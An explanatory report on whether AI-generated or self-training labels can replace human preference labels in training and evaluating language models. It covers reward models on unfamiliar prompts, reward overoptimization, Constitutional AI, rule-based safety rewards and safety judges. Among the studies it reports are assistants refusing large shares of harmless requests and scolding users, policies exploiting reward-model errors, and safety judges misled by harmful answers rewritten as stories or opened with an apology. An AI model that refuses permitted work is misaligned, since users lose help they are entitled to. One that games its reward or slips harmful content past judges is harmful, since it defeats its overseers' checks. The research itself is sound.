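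Test results also depend on whether judges rate each answer separately or rank the answers against each other. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), ratings of two answers disagreed with a direct ranking of the same two in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI. A substitute trained on one kind of judgment and tested on the other could score poorly even if it had learned the first kind well.

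### A cleaner comparison

A comparison that avoids most of these problems would keep everything the same except the labels:

1. Sample both answers in each pair from the policy that will be trained, and keep the pairs that are hard to call.
2. Have people and the AI labeler judge the same pairs under the same written instructions. Give the people enough time and the tools to check facts.
3. Train copies of the policy on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 human labels, and another on AI labels for all 40,000 pairs. Put equal effort into tuning each one, count any human labels used for tuning, and repeat the training runs.
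4. Train one more copy on labels from a version of the AI labeler without RLHF, to estimate the effect of inherited human feedback. Fine-tune another on the AI labeler's own answers, to see whether preference labels are needed at all.
5. Have people who labeled none of the training data compare the policies on new prompts, with a non-inferiority margin chosen in advance. Repeat some comparisons after rewriting the answers in a common style.

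If an LLM judge has to make some of the final comparisons, it should come from a different developer than the labeler, and evaluators should use a sample of human labels to correct its bias. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best such correction reduced GPT-4's bias toward related models from 17.8 points to 7.3, so some human comparisons would still be necessary.

The human labels would cost less than the list suggests because each smaller set can be part of the next, so the four sets need 40,000 labels instead of 75,000. If two policies are equally good, about 800 comparisons give an 80% chance of showing that the substitute's win rate is above 45%. Testing the AI-label policy against all four human-label policies would take about 3,200 comparisons. At Lambert's minimum price of $1 per judgment, the labels and comparisons would cost about $43,000.

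The 2023 RLAIF study by Lee and colleagues came fairly close to this design, but it used only one amount of human training data per task. The ties it found therefore can't show how many of those human labels the policies needed.

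## Do the savings hold on prompts unlike the training data?

Savings in human labels are less certain on unfamiliar prompts. Reward models lose accuracy on these prompts even when trained on human labels, and a self-trained model can be confident in its mistakes. Few experiments vary both the prompts and the source of the labels, so it is mostly unclear whether reward models lose less accuracy with human labels than with the substitutes. The self-training experiments by He and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues don't settle this, because their labeled and unlabeled pairs came from the same datasets.

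Suppose English-speaking crowdworkers compare answers to cooking questions, and a developer trains a reward model on their choices. The model can then run into four kinds of change:

- Users ask about drug doses instead of recipes.
- Users ask about recipes in Korean, or make many typing errors.
- Professional chefs start using the assistant, and they want shorter answers than the crowdworkers did.
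- Training changes the policy, which now writes answers unlike any that the crowdworkers compared.

Unlike the other three changes, a change of users can alter which answer is better. A reward model that perfectly predicts the crowdworkers' preferences could still be wrong about the chefs' preferences.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes changes in prompts from changes in answers. It notes that prompts can change when a reward model trained in one domain labels pairs from another. A developer using self-training to avoid buying labels in a new field would apply a reward model this way.

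### New topics and expert fields

A language model with no preference training may compare answers on a new topic better than a reward model trained on a narrow topic. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models on UltraInteract, whose pairs contrast correct and incorrect reasoning in math, code and logic. They tested the models on other UltraInteract pairs and on the reasoning category of RewardBench. All the methods started from Llama 3.1 8B.

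| Method | UltraInteract | RewardBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | About 94% | Below 50% |
| Language model trained to name the better answer | About 94% | 70.8% |
| Language model trained to reason before choosing | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Prompted language model, no preference training | 68.8% | 76.6% |

The Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance on new reasoning problems, although it was about 25 points more accurate than the prompted model on familiar ones. Formatting may be part of the reason. In every RewardBench math pair, the right answer is in a LaTeX box and the wrong one follows an "# Answer" heading, so a model that had learned to prefer one format could get most of these pairs right, or most of them wrong, without checking the math. But math makes up only about a third of the reasoning category.

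Broader training data narrowed the gap. After training on UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions, the best reward model that didn't write out its reasoning scored 78.9% on RewardBench, compared with 77.8% for the prompted model. The model trained to reason reached 81.9%.

Neither dataset's labels came from people, so the experiment compares ways of using labels, not human labels with AI labels. It still suggests that AI labels are safer than pseudo-labels in a new field, because a prompted labeler doesn't depend on what the developer's earlier labels covered.

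AI labelers also have difficulties in expert fields. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compares an LLM judge with experts in dietetics and mental health on questions about qualities such as accuracy, clarity and personalization. The judge generally agreed less with the dietitians than with the mental health experts. Telling it to act as an expert raised its agreement with experts on some questions, but noticeably lowered its agreement with the mental health experts about clarity. The study has no human-labeled reward model for comparison, and crowdworkers without the relevant training might agree with the experts even less than the judge does.

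### New wording and new languages

Human labels don't make a reward model robust to changes in wording. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should leave the better answer unchanged. The changes included paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors, putting spaces around punctuation, and swapping the formats of right and wrong math answers. The format swap alone lowered one leading model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Among the seven reward models that score answers directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

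They also trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, whose ratings come from human annotators. To make it more robust, they had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each answer and added a penalty for scoring the two versions differently:

$$L = \big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here *s* is the human rating and ỹ is the paraphrase. The second term needs no rating, so it adds no human labeling.

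| RewardBench category | Standard, original text | Standard, altered text | With penalty, original text | With penalty, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty seems to make the model worse on the original text but helps in all three categories on the altered text, so a developer who looked only at RewardBench would probably reject it. The penalty also improved the answers the model selected, which an LLM judge preferred to the standard model's selections in up to 59% of comparisons.

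Some of the alterations are extreme, such as putting ten quotation marks around the text. Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's score by only 5 to 7 points in these categories. Wu and colleagues did not train an AI-labeled version of the model, so their results don't show whether AI labels would have made it more or less brittle.

Evidence on languages has the same limitation. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models in 23 languages and finds a significant performance gap between English and the others. Reward models do better in languages with more available text and better translations of the test. Poor translations can obscure the difference between two answers, so part of the gap may come from the test itself.

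### New groups of people

If two groups prefer different answers in 20% of pairs, a reward model that predicts one group perfectly is right about the other only 80% of the time. More labels from the first group cannot change that, and neither can pseudo-labels based on them.

In the Skywork team's comparison of public datasets, human labels from another group predicted Arena users' votes less than 2 points better than AI labels did, and labels from other Arena users added about 4 more points. The datasets also differed in other ways, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much it matters who does the labeling.

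AI labelers can also match some groups better than others, as Omar and colleagues found with Latinx annotators, and naming the group in the prompt may not be enough. A small sample of labels from the new users would at least reveal the problem. With 100 labels, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

### When the policy's answers change

As a policy trains against a reward model, its measured reward keeps rising, but the true quality of its answers eventually falls. This is called overoptimization. Suppose the crowdworkers preferred slightly more detailed recipes, so the reward model learned to score longer recipes higher. At first, the policy improves by adding missing steps. Later, it writes recipes several times longer than any the crowdworkers compared, and the reward model still scores them highly even though the extra text makes them harder to follow.

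Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. The gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the policy's drift from the original model, then fell. They also varied the number of labels but found no simple formula for its effect.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds a similar pattern in DPO and related methods. If *d* is the square root of the drift, measured as KL divergence, the gain in quality is about

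$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain is back to zero at e times that distance, so a policy with about 2.7 times the best value of *d* is no better than before training. GPT-4's win rates served as the measure of quality in this study, and a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

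More labels allow a policy to drift further before its quality falls, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true rewards among answers, K is the allowed drift and M is the number of comparisons. The share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt is p, which stands for how well labels carry over from one prompt to another.

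If p is 1%, 10,000 labels allow a gain of at most 3.3σ, and 100,000 allow at most 3.9σ. The limit stops rising at a drift of 5.3 with the smaller set, equivalent to picking the best of about 550 answers, and at 7.6 with the larger set, equivalent to picking the best of about 5,400. The limit depends only on the product of p and M, so if labels are a tenth as relevant to a new kind of prompt, the effect on the limit there is the same as buying a tenth as many labels.

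Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. They used the smaller models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest true reward reached. This reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of labels. On a curve of this shape, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 labels comes by about 10,000. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fits about equally well, but growth in proportion to M or its square root fits much worse. The pattern also held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

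Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so adding labels also added prompts. The first 10,000 labels covered about 34 prompts, and the full set covered 1,000. Some of the improvement attributed to labels may therefore come from the wider range of topics. A developer also couldn't find the peak as the researchers did, because that requires knowing the true reward.

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues compared human labels with AI labels, because reward models supplied all the labels in both studies. Their results apply to errors that shrink as more labels are added. If an AI labeler has a consistent bias, adding more of its labels makes the reward model better at predicting the labeler's judgments, including the biased ones. The policy could then drift further before the labeler's approval falls, while people's approval might fall much sooner.

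Methods that reduce this kind of exploitation may not work on unfamiliar data either. According to *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), researchers have mostly tested such methods on data like the reward model's training set, and the leading methods struggle on other data. The paper proposes training the reward model to predict ratings of several qualities as well as overall preferences.

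### Why confidence thresholds can fail

The confidence threshold in self-training works only if confidence tracks accuracy, which is less likely on unfamiliar pairs. In an invented example, a reward model labels 1,000 pairs from a familiar domain and 1,000 from an unfamiliar one, and the developer keeps the labels with at least 80% confidence.

| | Familiar domain | Unfamiliar domain |
|---|---|---|
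| Accuracy on all 1,000 pairs | 80% | 65% |
| Pairs kept | 600 | 500 |
| Average confidence on kept pairs | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on kept pairs | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong labels kept | 60 | 150 |

The threshold improves accuracy in both domains, but 150 of the 500 labels it keeps in the unfamiliar domain are still wrong, and they look as trustworthy as the rest. If the errors are random, then by the formula for noisy labels, the 600 labels from the familiar domain are as useful as about 384 clean ones, and the 500 from the unfamiliar domain are only as useful as 80. If the errors follow a pattern, such as always favoring the more technical answer, the next model will learn that pattern.

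A developer who checks the reward model only on familiar pairs would find that its confidence matches its accuracy exactly. If people labeled 50 of the unfamiliar pairs the model kept, they would estimate its accuracy at about 70%, with a margin of error of 13 points, which is enough to show that 90% confidence is too high.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured this problem in a small reward model for English summaries. They translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German. The last column gives the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

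| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

LeVine and colleagues found that unfamiliar answers hurt a reward model's performance more than unfamiliar prompts did. When they randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the answers, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, but heavier changes lowered confidence too. The model was therefore most overconfident on answers that were only somewhat unfamiliar. They tested one reward model, so larger and newer ones may behave differently.

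They also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs with a score based on the overall level of the rewards. Rewards of 5 and 3 imply the same 88% confidence as rewards of −5 and −7, but the lower rewards may be a sign that neither answer resembles the training data. When a random pair with translated text was compared with a random English pair, the score marked the translated pair as less familiar 63% to 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The score could help decide which pairs to send to people, but it would miss many unfamiliar ones.

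Correcting an LLM judge's scores with human labels can fail for the same reason. The method Lee and colleagues recommend in their 2026 work on judges assumes the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on familiar pairs and 70% on unfamiliar ones. If a policy really wins 30% of the unfamiliar comparisons, its judged win rate will be 42%, and a correction based on the familiar error rate will give 40%. A correction based on error rates measured on the unfamiliar pairs would give the true 30%.

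### When unlabeled data from the new domain helps

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses unlabeled text from the new domain without assigning it pseudo-labels. Its method, DIAL, trains two small networks on top of a language model. One learns rewards from the labeled pairs. The other learns to use the language model's embeddings to tell the two domains apart, while the language model adjusts those embeddings to make this harder. If good answers in both domains end up with similar embeddings, the reward model can apply the preferences it learned to the new domain.

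They tested it with Gemma 2B on Reddit votes and on human scores for student essays. The table shows average accuracy across the Reddit tests and, for the essays, rank correlation with the human scores.

| Change | Old labels only | With unlabeled new data | With labels from both domains | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 67.9% | 69% |
| Formal text to ordinary Reddit posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% | 52% |
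| Essay fragments to full essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.857 | 14% |

In the language test, the unlabeled data worked as well as training only on labels in the new language, which gave an average of 65.9%. But the Korean, Thai and Chinese posts were machine translations of the English ones and kept the original votes, so the model still had to predict the same people's preferences.

The gain on essays may not come from the unlabeled data. A simpler method, which also trained the model to reproduce the preferred answers in the old domain, reached 0.562 without using any full essays. Judging an essay apparently requires something a model doesn't learn from labels on fragments of 10 to 100 words.

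Wu and Choudhury also used the method during reinforcement learning. After each round, they treated the policy's latest answers as the new domain and adapted the reward model to them. On a test of when to comply with requests and when to refuse, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a fixed reward model. The method may reduce the need to buy more labels as the policy changes, but the test measured only one narrow behavior.

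DIAL can also match the domains incorrectly. For example, the task might be to find the odd item out, with one vegetable among fruit in the labeled examples and one fruit among vegetables in the new ones. The model could treat the new domain's vegetables as if they were fruit and keep the rule "pick whatever isn't fruit" without learning what makes an item the odd one out. More varied unlabeled data makes this less likely.

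Under their theoretical guarantee, the error in the new domain is at most the error in the old one plus an amount that grows with the distance between the domains. The guarantee assumes that the same preferences hold in both. If Korean readers wanted blunter legal advice than English-speaking Reddit users, a model could not learn this from unlabeled Korean posts.

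## Do the savings hold on safety-relevant prompts?

AI labels can replace most human safety labels when a request is plainly harmful and the developer has written down how the assistant should respond. They are less reliable in borderline cases, where crowdworkers and experts also disagree with each other. People still have to check thousands of the assistant's answers before a developer can claim that dangerous failures are rare, whether humans or AI labeled the training data.

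A single safety score can combine three tasks that AI labels are not equally good at. A safe assistant has to refuse harmful requests, such as writing malware, answer harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python process, and handle messages with no obvious right response, such as a question about medication from someone who may be suicidal.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic with human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. In place of human labels about harm, they wrote 16 principles. One of them asks for the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The method works as follows:

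1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful behavior. When a user asks how to hack into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. The assistant criticizes its answer in light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. The new answer says that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy. After four rounds of this, the researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.
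3. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle.
4. A reward model trains on 182,831 of these AI labels and 135,296 human labels about helpfulness. The policy then trains against the reward model.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant significantly more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities. But the two assistants were trained to different standards. The human harm labels came from an earlier project, in which crowdworkers often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new comparison, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explains its objection over an evasive one if both are harmless. That instruction suited the principles but not the old labels. The result shows that a developer can update written principles more easily than a set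 of old labels, but not that AI labels beat human labels collected under the same instructions.

After too much training on the AI labels, the policy scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. When the labeling model reasoned step by step, its probabilities for every choice were close to 0% or 100%. The researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%, which made the policy's answers less extreme.

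### Avoiding needless refusals

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the labeling model to decide what counts as harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, gave an OpenAI model much more detailed instructions. They broke their safety policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticizes the user" and "complies with the request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the policy trains on the reward

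$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here R_helpful comes from a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness, φ_i is the probability that statement i is true, and w_i is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each prompt. For a request that the assistant should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. They chose weights that ranked the answers correctly. People labeled only 518 answers for safety, and the researchers used those labels to refine the grading model's instructions.

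For comparison, trained annotators rated four answers to each of almost 6,000 safety prompts, or more than 23,000 in all. The table compares policies trained with the rules, with these human labels, and with helpfulness data alone. People graded the first two rows, and a language model graded the third.

| Test | Helpfulness data only | Human safety labels | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without forbidden content | 93.6% | 100.0% | 97.3% |
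| Harmless requests answered | 98.1% | 84.7% | 97.0% |
| Unsafe requests from real users, answers without forbidden content | 69.3% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

The policy trained on human safety labels refused about 15% of harmless requests, five times as many as the policy trained with rules. But on real users' unsafe requests, the policy trained with rules produced forbidden content about 20 times as often, or 4 times as often according to two other automated graders.

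Mu and colleagues combine safety and willingness to answer into an F1 score, which is 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human labels. This score treats unsafe answers and needless refusals as about equally bad. Given the rates in the first two rows, the two policies would tie if an unsafe answer were 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal, and the human labels would come out ahead if it were worse than that. No single label-equivalence ratio can describe this result, because the rules did better than the full set of human labels at avoiding needless refusals but worse at avoiding unsafe answers.

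The refusals were partly due to how the researchers collected the human data. Their first policy trained on human labels refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a badly rated refusal among their four answers, so the reward model was trained on few examples showing that refusing could be wrong. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set, but that was enough to make the policy refuse harmless requests. The researchers then added refusals to the data as bad examples and used it to train the policy in the table. Better coverage of bad refusals might have reduced the refusals further without replacing the human annotators.

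Mu and colleagues also trained a policy on only 518 human-labeled answers. It did slightly worse than the policy trained with the rules on both safety and needless refusals, although different people had labeled the two sets of 518. A small number of labels seems more useful for correcting a grading model's instructions than for training a reward model. The method also needs a capable grading model. The largest one judged 94% of the statements correctly, compared with 75% for the next largest.

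### Recognizing plain harm

Many of the favorable results for AI labels and self-training come from tests in which the right answer is fairly clear. In the 2023 RLAIF study, training on AI labels produced harmless answers more often than training on human labels did, but the raters did not penalize needless refusals. Self-training raised Llama's score on RewardBench's safety section, which mostly rewards refusing harmful requests. The assistant that Anthropic trained with Claude 4 Sonnet's own labels did better on safety prompts than one trained on human labels, but a reward model scored the answers. Alizadeh and colleagues tested moral judgments on a dataset whose creators had discarded ambiguous cases.

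AI labels can match people closely on such clear cases. In *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, GPT-4o matched the human majority on 93.9% of judgments about how harmful a prompt was (Cohen's kappa 0.90). Each of the 35 annotators labeled only 20 examples.

Agreement was lower in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), where GPT-4 and native speakers judged answers in six languages. The native speakers considered 56.7% of one model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 flagged 30.8%, and they agreed on 66.8%. If these rates describe the same answers, the share that people flagged and GPT-4 missed is half the sum of the disagreement rate and the difference between the two harm rates:

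$$\tfrac12\big(33.2 + (56.7-30.8)\big) \approx 29.6\%$$

GPT-4 therefore missed about half of the answers that people considered harmful. For a safer version of the model, people judged 25.6% of answers harmful, while GPT-4 judged 11.2% harmful. By the same calculation, GPT-4 missed almost two-thirds of the harmful answers from this version. Agreement still rose to 81.8% because there were more safe answers to agree on.

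GPT-4 still ranked all four models in the study in the same order as people did. That is enough to choose between versions of a model, but a developer who relied on GPT-4's harm rates would think each version was about half as harmful as people found it.

### Changes in tone and style

Safety judges can miss harmful content when it appears in an unfamiliar style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in the style of a story. A person who labeled the rewritten answers without seeing the judges' verdicts gave every one its original label. The table shows how many harmful answers four safety judges classified as safe.

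| Judge | Original answers | Rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% |

One answer accounts for 2 points in the table, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. LLaMA Guard missed no more harm in the stories than in the original answers, but it wrongly flagged 18% of the safe answers, up from 12%. Rewriting the answers as bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. Text added deliberately to deceive the judges caused much larger errors.

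Tone affects comparisons between answers too. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 language models decide which of two answers was safer in 2,303 pairs that three people had also judged. The researchers also had the models compare answers with copies that began with an apology. One copy says that a chatbot cannot respond to the request, then provides the ten tweets the user wanted, claiming that chemtrails are real.

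The versions with and without an apology contain the same misinformation, so a good judge should call a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic version safer, and GPT-4o usually did. Command R tended to prefer the version without the apology, while the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected. When the two answers came from different models, adding an apology to one model's answers changed that model's win rate by up to 15 points.

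If a judge with this weakness labeled training data, a policy could learn to apologize and then comply. Comparing the labels with human ones might not reveal the problem, because the judges that agreed with people most often were not necessarily the least affected by tone. Combining several judges improved agreement and robustness but did not remove the effect. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

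### Borderline and expert cases

Human labels don't settle every safety question either. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a diverse group of 104 people in the US judged 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. A safety expert also labeled each conversation, and a panel of five experts verified the label. The experts and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts saw a problem in 30%, and only the majority saw one in 4%.

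With 104 raters per conversation, random errors would mostly average out, so the difference probably reflects different standards. The experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so their labels reflect company policy, which may be stricter than what the public wants. An AI labeler that perfectly predicted the majority would still disagree with the experts on a third of the conversations, so the developer has to decide whose judgment to follow before measuring how many human labels AI can replace.

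The ratings also varied between demographic groups. Latine raters agreed with one another more than other groups did by one measure, and White raters did by two others. Aroyo and colleagues caution that some of the disagreement may come from mistakes or poorly designed questions rather than sincere differences of opinion.

In *IndicSafe* (2026), people who spoke English and at least one Indic language checked GPT-4o's labels on 3,000 answers. They could label an answer safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The average kappa was 0.64, well below the 0.90 in *MME-Safety*. The paper suggests many disagreements were borderline cases, such as "ambiguous" versus "unsafe". But giving partial credit for these cases raised kappa only to 0.67, so they seem to explain only a small part of the gap.

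Some studies show annotators the AI's predictions, which makes the human labels less independent. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), one trained annotator sorted conversations with AI companions into eight kinds of unsafe interaction and a ninth category for the rest. Language models' labels had a kappa of 0.59 with the annotator's first labels. The annotator then revised those labels while looking at the models' predictions. This may have corrected real mistakes, but agreement with the final labels would probably overstate how well the models match a person who hasn't seen their predictions.

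### Hate-speech classifiers trained on human and AI labels

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to detect hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. The classifiers label single comments rather than compare answers, but the study reports costs and types of error in more detail than the preference studies.

Six crowdworkers labeled 5,000 comments, with one worker per comment for the 3,800 used in training and at least three per comment for the other 1,200, which were used mainly for testing. GPT-5.2 and the open-weight model Qwen3.5 labeled the same training comments and about 21,000 more. For each comment, the workers and models judged whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively.

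The researchers fine-tuned four small language models as classifiers. The table shows their macro-F1 scores, which give hostile and other comments equal weight.

| Training labels | Labeling cost | ModernGBERT | german-bert | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | $316 | 72.6 | 74.0 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 73.6 | 72.4 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 77.1 | 71.8 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
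| About 24,700 from Qwen3.5 | Own hardware | 74.8 | 73.9 | 72.4 | 73.0 |

The full set of GPT-5.2 labels beat the human labels on three of the four classifiers at about a tenth of the cost. Rough estimates from learning curves suggest that the number of human labels they replaced depends heavily on the classifier. With ModernGBERT, increasing the human labels from 530 to 3,800 raised the score from 67.7 to 72.6. If the score kept rising by the same amount per doubling, matching the 77.1 reached with GPT-5.2 labels would take about 23,000 human labels, or nearly one for each GPT-5.2 label. With german-bert, the same GPT-5.2 labels were worth only about 1,500 human labels.

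The test may have been somewhat unfair to the human labels, because each training label came from a single annotator, while each test label was a majority vote. It also puts the AI labels at a disadvantage wherever GPT-5.2's labels reflect a different definition of hostility from the crowdworkers', because the human majority is the standard. A domain expert relabeled 120 of the test comments and agreed with the majority on 88% of them.

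Classifiers trained on human labels or GPT-5.2's labels raised roughly two false alarms for every hostile comment they missed. Those trained on Qwen3.5's labels raised more than three. Both sets of AI labels made the classifiers more confident in their mistakes. The share of errors made with over 90% confidence was 2% to 14% with human labels, 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's.

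The averages also hid a large bias on one topic. GPT-5.2 labeled comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 did so 55 points more often. These comments were too few to affect the overall scores much, but people who criticize border policy would notice if a platform kept removing their comments.

Much of this probably applies to preference labels:

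- Specific questions can remove some bias. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for a single overall judgment instead, it labeled comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile 29 points more often than people did. With two questions, the difference was less than 1 point. The rule-based rewards similarly rely on many specific judgments.
- Confidence is a poor guide to which AI labels people should check. If a reward model trained on AI labels is also more confident in its mistakes, a developer who sends only the uncertain pairs to people would miss more of them.

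The size of the saving is less likely to carry over. The human labels cost only 8 cents each, because judging a short comment takes much less time than comparing two long answers. Also, most people who write the comments a hate-speech classifier sorts don't know how it works, whereas a policy learns to exploit its reward model's errors.

### Why averages mislead when failures are rare

An assistant can have a high overall safety rate and still fail on many dangerous requests. If 1% of requests are dangerous and it complies with half of those, 99.5% of its answers are still safe. This can also happen in tests with a larger share of dangerous prompts. In Mu and colleagues' human evaluation, the policy trained with rules avoided forbidden content in 97.3% of its answers. The reported margins of error suggest that this rate covers all of the roughly 350 prompts, only 70 of which called for a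 refusal. In that case, about ten answers contained forbidden content, and if all of these were responses to the 70 dangerous prompts, the policy failed on about one in seven of them.

A test with no failures doesn't prove that failures never happen. If people check n randomly chosen cases and find no failure, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n. For 3,000 cases,

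$$p \approx \frac{3}{3{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

A developer could therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, a million dangerous requests would still produce 1,000 unsafe answers. The policy trained on human safety labels had no failures in the same evaluation, but the evaluation included only 70 dangerous prompts, so the policy's failure rate on them could be as high as 4%.

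The calculation assumes that the 3,000 cases resemble the requests the assistant will receive and that the people checking them notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit rises to 0.2%. Missed failures are a realistic concern because the raters in DICES often saw no problem where the experts did.

Comparing two ways of training takes many more test cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a failure rate of 0.1% and one of 0.2%, a developer would need about 23,500 cases for each policy. A study with a few hundred safety prompts can't show that AI labels are as good as human labels at preventing rare failures, even if both policies pass every case.

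A safety judge can reduce how much people have to read by flagging answers for them to check. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are unsafe, and the judge has WildGuard's error rates on ordinary text, missing 2% of unsafe answers and flagging 12% of safe ones. It would flag about 12,100 answers, and people who read only those would find 98 of the 100 unsafe ones. But if the unsafe answers were written as stories, the judge would miss about 12 of them. To discover this, people would also have to read a random sample of the answers the judge passed.

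At Lambert's minimum price of $1 per judgment, checking 3,000 answers would cost at least $3,000, and more if the cases needed experts. That is much less than the $50,000 a developer would save by replacing 50,000 human training labels, but the developer has to repeat the checks whenever further training changes how the assistant responds.
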